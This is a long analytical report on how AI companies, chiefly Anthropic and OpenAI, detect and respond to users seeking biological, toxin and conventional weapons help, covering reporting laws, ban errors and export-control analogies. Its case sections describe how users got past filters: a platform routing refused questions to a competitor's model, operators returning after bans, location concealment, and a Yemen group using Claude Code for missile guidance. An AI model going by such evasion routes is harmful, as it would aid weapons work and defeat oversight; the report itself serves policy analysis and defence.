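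Reviewers will still make mistakes. Suppose that 500 banned users include five who mean to harm someone. Reporting all 500 would expose 495 harmless people to a police investigation. If reviewers instead recognise four of the five dangerous users and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, the police would receive about 29 names, four of them dangerous users, and one dangerous user would go unreported. Many people would accept those odds for a phone call or a visit from a trained officer, but few would accept them for an armed raid.

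Privacy is another reason not to report users too readily. People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell a doctor or a friend, and OpenAI's usage policies promise to monitor users "with privacy safeguards in place". If asking about poison could lead to a police report, a parent might hesitate to ask about something a child has swallowed, while a careful attacker would move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The users in the Journal's report were spread around the world, and in some countries the police might punish a person just for asking.

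Providers have options between banning a user and calling the police. A ban protects the assistant but stops the provider from seeing what the person does next. OpenAI can now switch an account to a stricter boundary and monitor it more closely, which lets it see what the user does for a while longer but risks giving them another useful answer. A ban is safer once reviewers have seen enough to decide, and until then monitoring makes more sense. Reports should probably go to a specialised public office rather than a local police station, where few officers could judge a conversation about virology. The United States already has a central organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material from online companies and passes them to the police.

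OpenAI is now more open about referring users to law enforcement. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell from the figure whether referrals have increased. The figure also covers threats of all kinds, with no separate count for poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027, which would be much more useful if they included how many accounts reviewers had looked at and how many referrals the police had found worth pursuing.

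OpenAI is also adding milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI then doesn't have to judge a teenager's purpose, but a student with an innocent question is denied the same details as one planning an attack.

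### What the law requires

OpenAI broke no US reporting law by not reporting the cases. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) explains that no federal statute requires AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons. Congress has imposed a similar duty before, requiring online providers to report child sexual abuse material that they find. The Stored Communications Act allows but does not oblige providers of communications services to disclose messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Courts haven't settled how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI.

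The newer laws on AI deal mainly with the risks of a model and with incidents that have already happened.

| Law | Duty to assess or reduce risk | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents, to the state within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
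| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fills in the details of the AI Act. Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and must make a first report within ten days if they reasonably suspect that their model helped cause a death. This rule could have applied if one of the ChatGPT users in the EU had poisoned someone with the model's help. A question that leads to no known harm doesn't count as a serious incident.

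California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons. Developers must report actual harm resulting from such a risk. A single poisoning would normally fall outside the law, and so would the accounts OpenAI banned, as far as anyone knows. The law does have some influence on screening, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its published safety framework. None of the three laws specifies which filter a company must use or how many harmful requests it may miss.

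Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to requiring companies to report users. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that someone is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The crime doesn't have to be imminent. But lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and a question about a toxin probably wouldn't trigger this duty without other signs of a crime.

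Members of Congress have proposed further requirements in two bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including CBRN threats. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Both bills mainly address dangerous systems, so a company that complied with them could still have to decide for itself when a user's questions justify calling the police.

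Lawmakers who wanted to make that decision for companies could start from the EU's rules on chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. They can consider what the customer is buying, how much, and whether the explanation makes sense. An AI company would need an equally concrete description of a suspicious conversation, and it would have to exclude questions from toxicologists and crime writers.

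## Five cases of biology research that Anthropic shut off

Anthropic published its five cases in the biology part of its September 2026 threat report, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's banned accounts from a newspaper. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The people in the five cases were working scientists who wanted help with ordinary research tasks, such as planning a study, analysing data or writing a grant application.

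Anthropic's investigators found all the misuse described in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so these five can't show how common such research is among Claude's users.

Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and the research techniques. Its account of the five cases comes down to this:

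| Case | Help sought | Model | What the filter did | What raised suspicion | Why Anthropic banned the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Writing a grant application for gain-of-function research | Not named | Blocked every exchange about the application | The work was to take place at a military institute | No single rule named |
| Avian influenza | Planning studies, analysing data and editing text on how the virus adapts to mammals | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Guarded the stronger models but not these two | Pandemic potential; a hidden identity; signs that the group had virus samples | No single rule named |
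| Orthopoxviruses | Writing a complete grant application on how the viruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 | Let it through | A state-linked laboratory; live viruses; a disguised account | No single rule named |
| Venom peptides | Cataloguing venom molecules and designing new ones as medicines | Not named | Let most of it through, by design | Some molecules could paralyse; state support | Evading the location rules |
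| Toxin redesign | Redesigning toxins on a computer and writing progress reports | Not named | Let most of it through, by design | A request to keep the toxins' identities vague; a state programme | Breaking the location rules |

### Chikungunya and bird flu

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about changing how well the virus spreads and escapes immunity. Staff still investigated the request after it was blocked. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

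Anthropic found that the request came from a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers knew that these customers disliked the filter, and had set up the platform to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

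The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models, and treated it as a fault if a sensitive one reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, presumably because a biology filter doesn't block ordinary software. Although the filter had stopped the chikungunya project's application, Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. Anthropic concluded from these outputs that the work had gone further than a funding proposal.

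It's also unclear how much the refusals hindered the researchers. Physician Céline Gounder notes in a newsletter article, *Anthropic report* (2026), that Anthropic didn't say which other model received the refused questions or whether it answered them. If the other model answered, Anthropic's filter kept Claude out of the project but did little to slow the work.

The bird flu researcher got much more help from Claude, exchanging thousands of messages with it over several weeks. The researcher was studying how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Roughly half of the people with confirmed infections have died, but the viruses don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Knowing which changes would let them do so could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone make one.

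All the messages went to Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic places both in its weakest class and says that neither can do expert-level biology, so it estimates that Claude's help was mainly "clerical". That is an odd word for some of the help, because the researcher also used Claude to design studies, interpret results and decide which experiments mattered most. A colleague who did all that would expect to be named on the paper. Anthropic's argument about the quality of the help is stronger, because a specialist probably gains little from a weak model's suggestions.

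Anthropic says its filters forced the researcher onto weaker models. It may well be right, since the filters on its stronger models block this kind of research. But Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model, and someone sending thousands of messages might have chosen a small model because it is cheap. In either case, restricting the researcher to small models provides protection only as long as those models stay weak.

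The company says all the evidence pointed to a plan in its very early phases, but it also counts the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes, because the labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group already had virus samples. Both may be true if an established laboratory was planning something new. In that case, the group's main assets were its samples and staff, and Claude's contribution was small by comparison.

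### The application that Opus 5 wrote

Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. A state-associated laboratory wanted funding to study how these viruses shut down the body's defences, and to confirm that removing one of the genes responsible weakens the virus in mice. Claude Opus 5 wrote the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The account used for the application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

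The filter let this through because the project was about weakening a virus, a normal aim in vaccine research. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. The filter made no obvious mistake, because it classified this dual-use knowledge by the project's apparent purpose.

This case is the most informative of the five about current models. Anthropic published its safety report on Opus 5 in July 2026, so the grant application can't be one of the older cases, and supplying the hypothesis is more than "clerical" help. It is harder to tell how much the help was worth. A grant application is a plan, and a laboratory equipped to handle live orthopoxviruses presumably has people who can write one. Opus 5 may have saved them a few weeks of writing or given them an idea they wouldn't have had. Anthropic doesn't say whether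 any specialist judged the science.

Fable 5's broader filter might not have helped much. By August its fallback for virology questions was Opus 5, the model that wrote the application, so a customer who had asked Fable 5 for the same application would have been switched to Opus 5.

### Venoms and toxins

In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules from many animals, and then a program for designing improved versions of them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis, and some came from toxins whose export is restricted because they could be used to incapacitate people. The researcher evidently knew about the dual-use risks of protein design, having cited articles on them.

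In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer, again mostly with medical aims, as part of a national research programme. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority for research. The researcher wrote the quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the virus protein vague.

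Claude's filter barely interfered with either project. Anthropic says the filter wasn't meant to, because the company built it to stop novices from recreating known weapons. These researchers were trained, and their compounds were new. A toxin also doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does.

It would be hard to widen such a filter without blocking useful work. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine and muscle spasms. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for suicides and assassinations, and neuroscientists use it to study how nerves carry signals. Each toxin is useful because of the same property that made it a weapon, so a filter that blocked questions about that property would also block questions from medicine and neuroscience.

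Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026, before it released Fable 5, whose filter catches most toxicology and molecular design. The two cases therefore show how much a narrow filter covers, but they don't test Fable 5's broad filter. ABC7 San Francisco also reports that none of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

The filter blocked the requests in only one of the five cases. In the other four, Claude helped until someone at Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. For stopping trained scientists, the investigators therefore mattered more than the filter. Some coverage gave the filter too much credit, including Gounder's subtitle, which says that Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats".

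### Bans for being in the wrong place

Anthropic gives a specific reason for only two of the five bans. In both toxin cases, the researchers had violated its location policy by using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. In the other three cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts after an investigation but doesn't name a rule. Common Dreams quotes an NBC News report that in all five cases Anthropic suspected links to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment of location and identity, or both.

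A location rule lets Anthropic prove a breach without deciding what a scientist intends. The company also avoids having to tell a working scientist that it considers the research weapons development.

The drawback is that such a ban doesn't show where Anthropic draws the line in biology. A venom researcher in Ohio or Lyon who reads about the fourth case can't tell whether the same project would be allowed there. Read literally, the property test in the November 2026 weapons clause covers the chikungunya project, and probably the orthopoxvirus one too. The misuse that Anthropic drew on for that revision may have included these cases.

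The bans are not evidence of weapons work either, because Anthropic would have been entitled to close all these accounts even if their owners had been studying something harmless, such as wheat.

Users can also easily persist despite location-based bans, as the chikungunya platform's operator did. Anthropic says it uses what it learns from each investigation in its monitoring and continues to ban accounts connected with the platform as it finds them.

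Closing an account also ends whatever the company was learning from it. Anthropic argues that AI providers could give governments early warning, because scientists' questions reveal unpublished plans that governments can't see. That is plausible, but it also gives any foreign scientist, honest or not, a reason to stop using Claude. A researcher who expects an American company to read a draft and describe it to an American agency will prefer a model that runs on the laboratory's own computers. Providers are therefore likely to learn less if they openly act as a source of intelligence.

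### Thirty days of research

In a broader search that received much less attention than the five cases, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't identify the projects or say how many belonged to the second group. If "most" means more than half, from two to 17 projects could have been worrying, and two would call for a very different response than 17. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of the five cases were found in this search.

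Even so, the search gives a rough idea of what research at such institutions usually looks like, which the five cases can't. Anthropic selected the activity by who was behind it rather than by how alarming it was, and mostly found the science one would expect from a university or hospital. A link to a hostile state on its own is therefore a poor sign of weapons work.

The search covered only activity that Anthropic had kept and could trace to an institution, so 35 is a minimum for the total. It would have missed people who hid their affiliation well. Those people are more likely than average to have something to hide, so the share of ordinary science could be lower among the projects Anthropic missed.

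### Weapons programme or ordinary science

Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that Anthropic doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons, "but a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning".

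Others assumed that the users meant harm, which Anthropic had left open. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, read the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, had also read it and saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

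Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected to that step. He told Gounder that nobody can determine from these cases whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens involved occur naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health there, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't suspicious in itself either, since the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. Koblentz accepted that hidden access can signal a weapons programme, but it can also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their work and careers. A second, anonymous expert said that the cases fit legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

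A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that 1 in 100 biology projects in a blocked country serves a weapons programme. Every scientist there who uses Claude has to get round the block, so the evasion leaves the chance at 1 in 100. A sign raises that chance only to the extent that it is more common in weapons projects than in ordinary ones. If 60% of weapons projects take place at military institutes and only 6% of ordinary ones do, a project at a military institute has about a 9% chance of serving a weapons programme. With these invented numbers, Anthropic would be right to investigate, and Weber would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

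The vague progress reports in the fifth case are more informative than the evasion, because the researcher didn't need them to get access to Claude. They too could have an innocent explanation, since scientists are often secretive about unpublished work and a national programme may have its own rules about what reports can include.

Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic had some of this evidence. It knew of state support in both toxin cases, and in the venom case it cited international assessments that raise concerns about that country's work on the same class of toxins. But it withheld the details others would need to weigh this evidence.

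Anthropic compares these cases to Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that hid its purpose from most of its researchers. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, the programme's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned what their work was for only after promotion into an inner circle. This is why a medical goal or a sincere researcher doesn't reassure Anthropic.

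But the comparison can't show that any of the five projects belonged to such a programme, because an honest laboratory would leave the same chat log. And if looking harmless counts against scientists because sophisticated actors also look harmless, scientists have no way to rebut the suspicion. An AI company reading its users' messages has no source comparable to Alibek, who could reveal what Biopreparat was for because he had helped to run it.

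The cases also don't match what many specialists worry about most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Their main concern was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled groups and states. The people Anthropic found worked at established institutions and were already skilled long before they used Claude.

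### A disclosure that nobody required

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and disclosing them. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," Gounder quotes him as saying. He said that no US government policy requires companies to assess advanced models for biological risks to national security. Even California's SB 53 wouldn't have required Anthropic to disclose the five research projects, which had harmed nobody.

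Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, drew a harsher conclusion from the same facts. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the country was relying on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, and that Congress should ban using AI to develop them. Such a ban would change less than it seems to, because developing a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States. It is harder to decide which research counts as developing one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies now make such value judgements for whole societies without any democratic oversight.

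Because the disclosure was voluntary, Anthropic also decided how much to reveal. It had good reasons to leave out names and technical details. If the scientists are innocent, naming them could ruin their careers or endanger them, and describing the techniques could help someone else use them. But without this information, outsiders can't check the company's reading of the evidence. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but nothing in Volz's account suggests that they saw the conversations behind it. The authorities and companies that Anthropic informed about the chikungunya platform may know more, but they haven't commented publicly.

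Anthropic has faced this objection before. In November 2025 it attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining how it had identified the culprits, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic hasn't said which countries the biology cases involve, which protects innocent people and also leaves no government in a position to rebut its claims.

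Mistrust between China and the United States makes independent checks harder to arrange but also more useful. Less than two weeks before the report came out, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. It demanded that any substantive talks wait for proof that American AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

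### Is verified access the only safe way?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that the "only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users. It argues that filters can't detect intent, so they can't allow the good uses of dual-use biology while blocking the bad ones. At the end of its account, the company takes a more moderate position, calling for filters on the most dangerous content and trusted access for the rest. It also wants providers to keep records of what users ask, because nobody can investigate a conversation without a record of it.

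The first half of the argument holds up well, whatever the five scientists wanted. They would have sent the same messages whether or not they were honest. If they were honest, the filter correctly allowed help with the venom project and wrongly blocked the chikungunya application, and if they were not, the reverse is true.

In these cases a verification officer would have seen real scientists with plausible projects. Anthropic says the bird flu researcher worked in "a credible institutional context". The main reason to reject them would have been their country, so verification would have worked mostly as a better location check. That would still be an improvement, because applicants would have to prove who they are before they get access, whereas now the company has to catch them afterwards. But Anthropic wouldn't have learned from it whether the projects were dangerous. The same scientists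 might have qualified at a university in a permitted country, and they would then have had a stronger model and a looser filter for the same experiments.

Weber wants whole countries excluded. He told the Times that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons and that this makes it imperative to deny their researchers these models. On that view, verification doesn't require judging individual projects. Excluding whole countries hurts the ordinary civilian scientists who made up most of Anthropic's 30-day search, and patients in their countries. The policy is easier to defend if the models are far ahead of anything those scientists can get elsewhere.

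The chikungunya platform shows how weak that condition is. Once Claude refused, the platform's developers sent the questions to another company's model. Anthropic says its competitors have taken similar steps with their best biology models, but every provider of a good enough model would have to do the same, and the makers of open-weight models can't. Guerra, of the research organisation RAND, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open biological tools and data are the greater concern. Guerra also favours tiered access to the datasets that would be most useful for misuse, which is a reason to extend Anthropic's approach beyond chatbots rather than abandon it. Axios adds that restricting what is public could slow science.

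Some safeguards don't depend on an AI model's output. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that companies that make synthetic DNA screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, verify the customer, and report those who fail the check. This catches people when they try to get physical material, whether their plan came from Claude, another model or a textbook. It would have done less about the bird flu project, whose researchers probably had the virus already, and a state can make its own DNA. Still, DNA suppliers and AI companies see different evidence and will make different mistakes, so the two checks together are stronger than either one.

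Anthropic also stands to gain from its conclusion. It sells verified access, and when it published the report it was preparing to go public, when a reputation for catching dangerous users is worth money. Rules that made verification standard would cost a small competitor more than they cost Anthropic, which already has a programme. But Anthropic also disclosed that its newest Opus model wrote a virology grant for a disguised account, and that an operator it had banned was back within days. A company that cared only about its image wouldn't have volunteered this, so the disclosures make the report's facts more believable. They do less to support its recommendation, because evidence that the filters fail also helps Anthropic sell verified access as a supplement to them.

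Outsiders could test the recommendation without learning any names. Anthropic could give independent biologists the five conversations mixed with similar ones from verified users and ask them to pick out the suspicious projects. If they couldn't, that would confirm that content alone is not enough. If they could, a better filter or more human review might achieve much of what Anthropic expects from verification. The Belfer Center proposes licensed private auditors to enforce biological safeguards on advanced models, under goals set by the government. Those auditors would be well placed to run the test. Anthropic's own policy framework, written mainly for the US government, makes a similar request. It calls on developers of the most capable models to bring in external evaluators, disclose incidents on an ongoing basis and answer to the government for what they find.

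## Missile, drone and procurement work that looked like ordinary engineering

The biologists whose accounts Anthropic closed eventually had to name a virus or a toxin, and a filter can recognise those names. The same September 2026 report describes six cases of conventional weapons work, in which people mostly wanted code, specifications and price quotes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented this as a new form of misuse, and that the users had access to its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos ones.

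These cases matter for chemical, biological and nuclear screening because those weapons have to reach their targets, and a missile designed to carry conventional explosives may also be able to carry them. This is one reason Anthropic's weapons ban covers delivery systems. But someone working on a delivery system may never mention the payload. Software that keeps a rocket stable does much the same job as software that keeps a survey drone level in the wind, and an order for sensors can look the same whether it comes from a hospital or a missile factory.

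### The cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and other missile designs. Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area (Associated Press, *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says*, 2026), but Anthropic doesn't say whether the group belonged to them.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing the code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Many software companies now work like this, so the arrangement itself wasn't suspicious.

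Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic gives no numbers, so it's hard to say how much the blocking slowed the work. The group still fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

The failed test is weak evidence about how much Claude helped. Engineers expect early tests to fail, and the fault may have been in the hardware, which Anthropic couldn't see.

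Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so its members can keep using it to test designs. One of the China-based users had also connected software built with Claude to a model on an internal network. The bans stopped these users from getting more help from Claude, but Anthropic could have prevented them from having the tools only by recognising the projects before the software worked.

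### The Moscow procurement manager

A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager sought German-made magnetic sensors, space-grade solar cells and oxygen equipment for aircrew, among other goods, through suppliers and middlemen in China and Hong Kong. The sensors were supposedly for civilian biomedical work. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard, which is an armed force.

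Claude drafted emails and tender documents, searched for suppliers, and used browser tools to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender. None of this takes rare expertise. Claude mainly saved the manager time, since a clerk would otherwise have done the work by hand.

Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to catch because each request seems "individually mundane". That is a fair description of the quotes, tenders and supplier searches, but the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls. A classifier could have detected the purpose from any one of those briefing requests. Perhaps nobody had trained one to look for sanctions evasion, in which case the problem was partly a gap in what the classifiers covered.

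After banning the account, Anthropic set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones. The manager had said that at least one order had already shipped, and Anthropic could not recall any goods by banning the account.

In the other four cases, users in China worked on an anti-torpedo system, on software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and on intelligence about directed-energy weapons, while freelancers in Russia built software for a swarm of attack drones.

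### One request or a whole account

A single question about flight software gives almost no indication of why someone wants the answer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which discusses the biology cases, argues that safeguards need to recognise the larger pattern instead of judging each prompt in isolation. In theory, the gain from doing this can be very large.

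Suppose that one in 100,000 accounts that write flight software belongs to a weapons project, and that a typical request is 1.2 times as likely to come from one of those accounts as from a civilian one. Each request then multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after *n* requests

odds of a weapons project ≈ 1.2^*n* / 100,000

After one request, the odds of a weapons project are about 1 in 83,000. After 50 requests they are about 1 in 11, and after 75 they are nearly 9 to 1 in favour.

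This calculation treats every request as fresh evidence, but most requests aren't. Once ten of them have shown that a user writes software for small aircraft, the next 65 may only repeat this, and a company that makes survey drones would send them too. If only ten of the 75 add anything, the odds are still about 1 in 16,000. A long history helps most when it contains inconsistencies. In the Moscow account, the emails to suppliers presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation, while the briefings gave the director a different story.

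Even a whole account can be too small a unit to review. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone group and found that eight had done only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who judged those eight one at a time would have passed them all. The group also opened its accounts months before it started work on the drones in mid-May 2026, so a clean record up to that point would not have predicted the drone work.

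In the weapons development cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. This makes sense if the same few people control all the accounts, because they could otherwise continue from another one. But if Anthropic had linked one of the eight accounts by mistake, its owner would have lost access because of a stranger's work. Pointing to innocent conversations would hardly have helped the owner appeal, since the other seven accounts had them too.

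Nobody has published an error rate for weapons bans. The closest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers violations of every kind. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. It reversed about 0.1% of all bans and 3.3% of those appealed, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. If Anthropic was wrong just as often about the users who didn't appeal, it made about 47,000 mistakes. The real number is probably lower because spammers have little reason to appeal, but some honest users presumably left without appealing.

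Judging accounts over time also means keeping and reading more of what people write. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable users must let Anthropic keep 30 days of records. That period is as short for an engineering project as for a biology one. The records hold clients' code, unreleased designs and supplier prices. In the drone case, Anthropic had to examine the contents of eight accounts to find out that they were harmless.

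A provider could limit the intrusion by reviewing an account's history only when a particular request gives it a reason to, as the Moscow briefings might have. It would then never examine most users' histories. But this has the same weakness as judging requests one at a time, because a project made up entirely of mundane requests would never trigger a review.

### What export control asks

Governments have dealt with goods like the magnetic sensors for decades, and they don't expect an item alone to show its purpose. Export officers ask what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence even for an item that isn't on the list of controlled goods if the authorities warn that it may be meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. An exporter who already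 knows of such a purpose has to tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

An AI provider can copy some of this.

| Export-control check | What an AI provider can do |
|---|---|
| Identify the buyer and search sanctions lists | Copy it, once it verifies identities |
| Establish the destination | Restrict where people use the assistant, but not where they take the results |
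| Identify the end user | Ask, though the customer may be working for someone else |
| Obtain a statement of end use | Copy it, and compare the statement with later requests |
| Leave the decision to a licensing office | Very little, because no office licenses ordinary AI answers |
| Inspect the goods after delivery | Nothing comparable, because users can copy code and run it in private |

Anthropic has begun verifying identities for "a few use cases", according to a help page preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. A verified name and employer would probably have been enough to turn away the Moscow manager. Verification would be less useful against a trading company in a permitted country that buys for others. Even with the manager's conversations, Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the final customer for some orders had ties to the Russian government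 or defence industry.

A statement of end use is easy to fake, as the biomedical explanation for the sensors may have been. An AI provider can be better placed than an exporter to spot a false one. The sensor supplier would have seen only an enquiry from a research organisation, whereas Anthropic had the enquiry and the briefing behind it. If a provider asked engineers at the start of a project what their software was for, it could also check the answer against months of later work, which an exporter can rarely do after shipping the goods.

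Speed is a bigger obstacle. A manufacturer can wait weeks for permission to ship one machine, but a programmer expects an answer in seconds and may ask for hundreds in a day. The provider would therefore have to ask about end use once per project, and only for a small part of its traffic. Export rules generally exempt information that is already public, which is a sensible precedent for leaving the rest alone. A student who wants an autopilot explained is asking for textbook material. Asking who will use the software is easier to justify when a customer has an agent write guidance code for weeks, because the result is closer to a product.

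The last check in the table is the one whose absence would matter most to an AI provider. Officials can visit a factory to see whether a machine is where the buyer promised it would be, but nobody can check on the toolkit in Yemen that way.

### The new classifiers

Anthropic has launched new classifiers to detect and block traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development. It announced them in September without saying how many harmful requests they catch or how many harmless ones they block. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the underlying engineering is dual use, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it than to leave the risk unaddressed. That is a good argument for launching them, but it doesn't give outsiders a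 way to judge how well they work.

Explosives are probably much easier to screen for than weapons software. They have names that a classifier can recognise, as pathogens do, although mining and demolition companies will ask about many of the same ones. Guidance software may contain no word that identifies it as weapons work. Separate results for explosives and weapons software would be much more useful than a combined score. Anthropic also didn't say whether the classifiers judge single exchanges or longer stretches of work. Procurement like the Moscow manager's would mostly get past a classifier that judges single exchanges.

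Anthropic accepts that the misuse it found is "not just a Claude problem". Users whom Claude refuses to help can also try an open-weight model. In Anthropic's simulated tests of intelligence work and weapons software, the open-weight models it tested typically scored between its Sonnet and Mythos classes. The tests didn't measure how much a person gains from the help, and a shortage of materials would still hold many groups back.

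The China-based developer already had a model on an internal network but still used Claude to build the targeting software, and the group in Yemen kept returning even though Claude blocked many of its requests. Both apparently found Claude worth the trouble. As long as that remains true, blocking these users deprives them of something useful, but Anthropic expects open-weight models to match Claude eventually.
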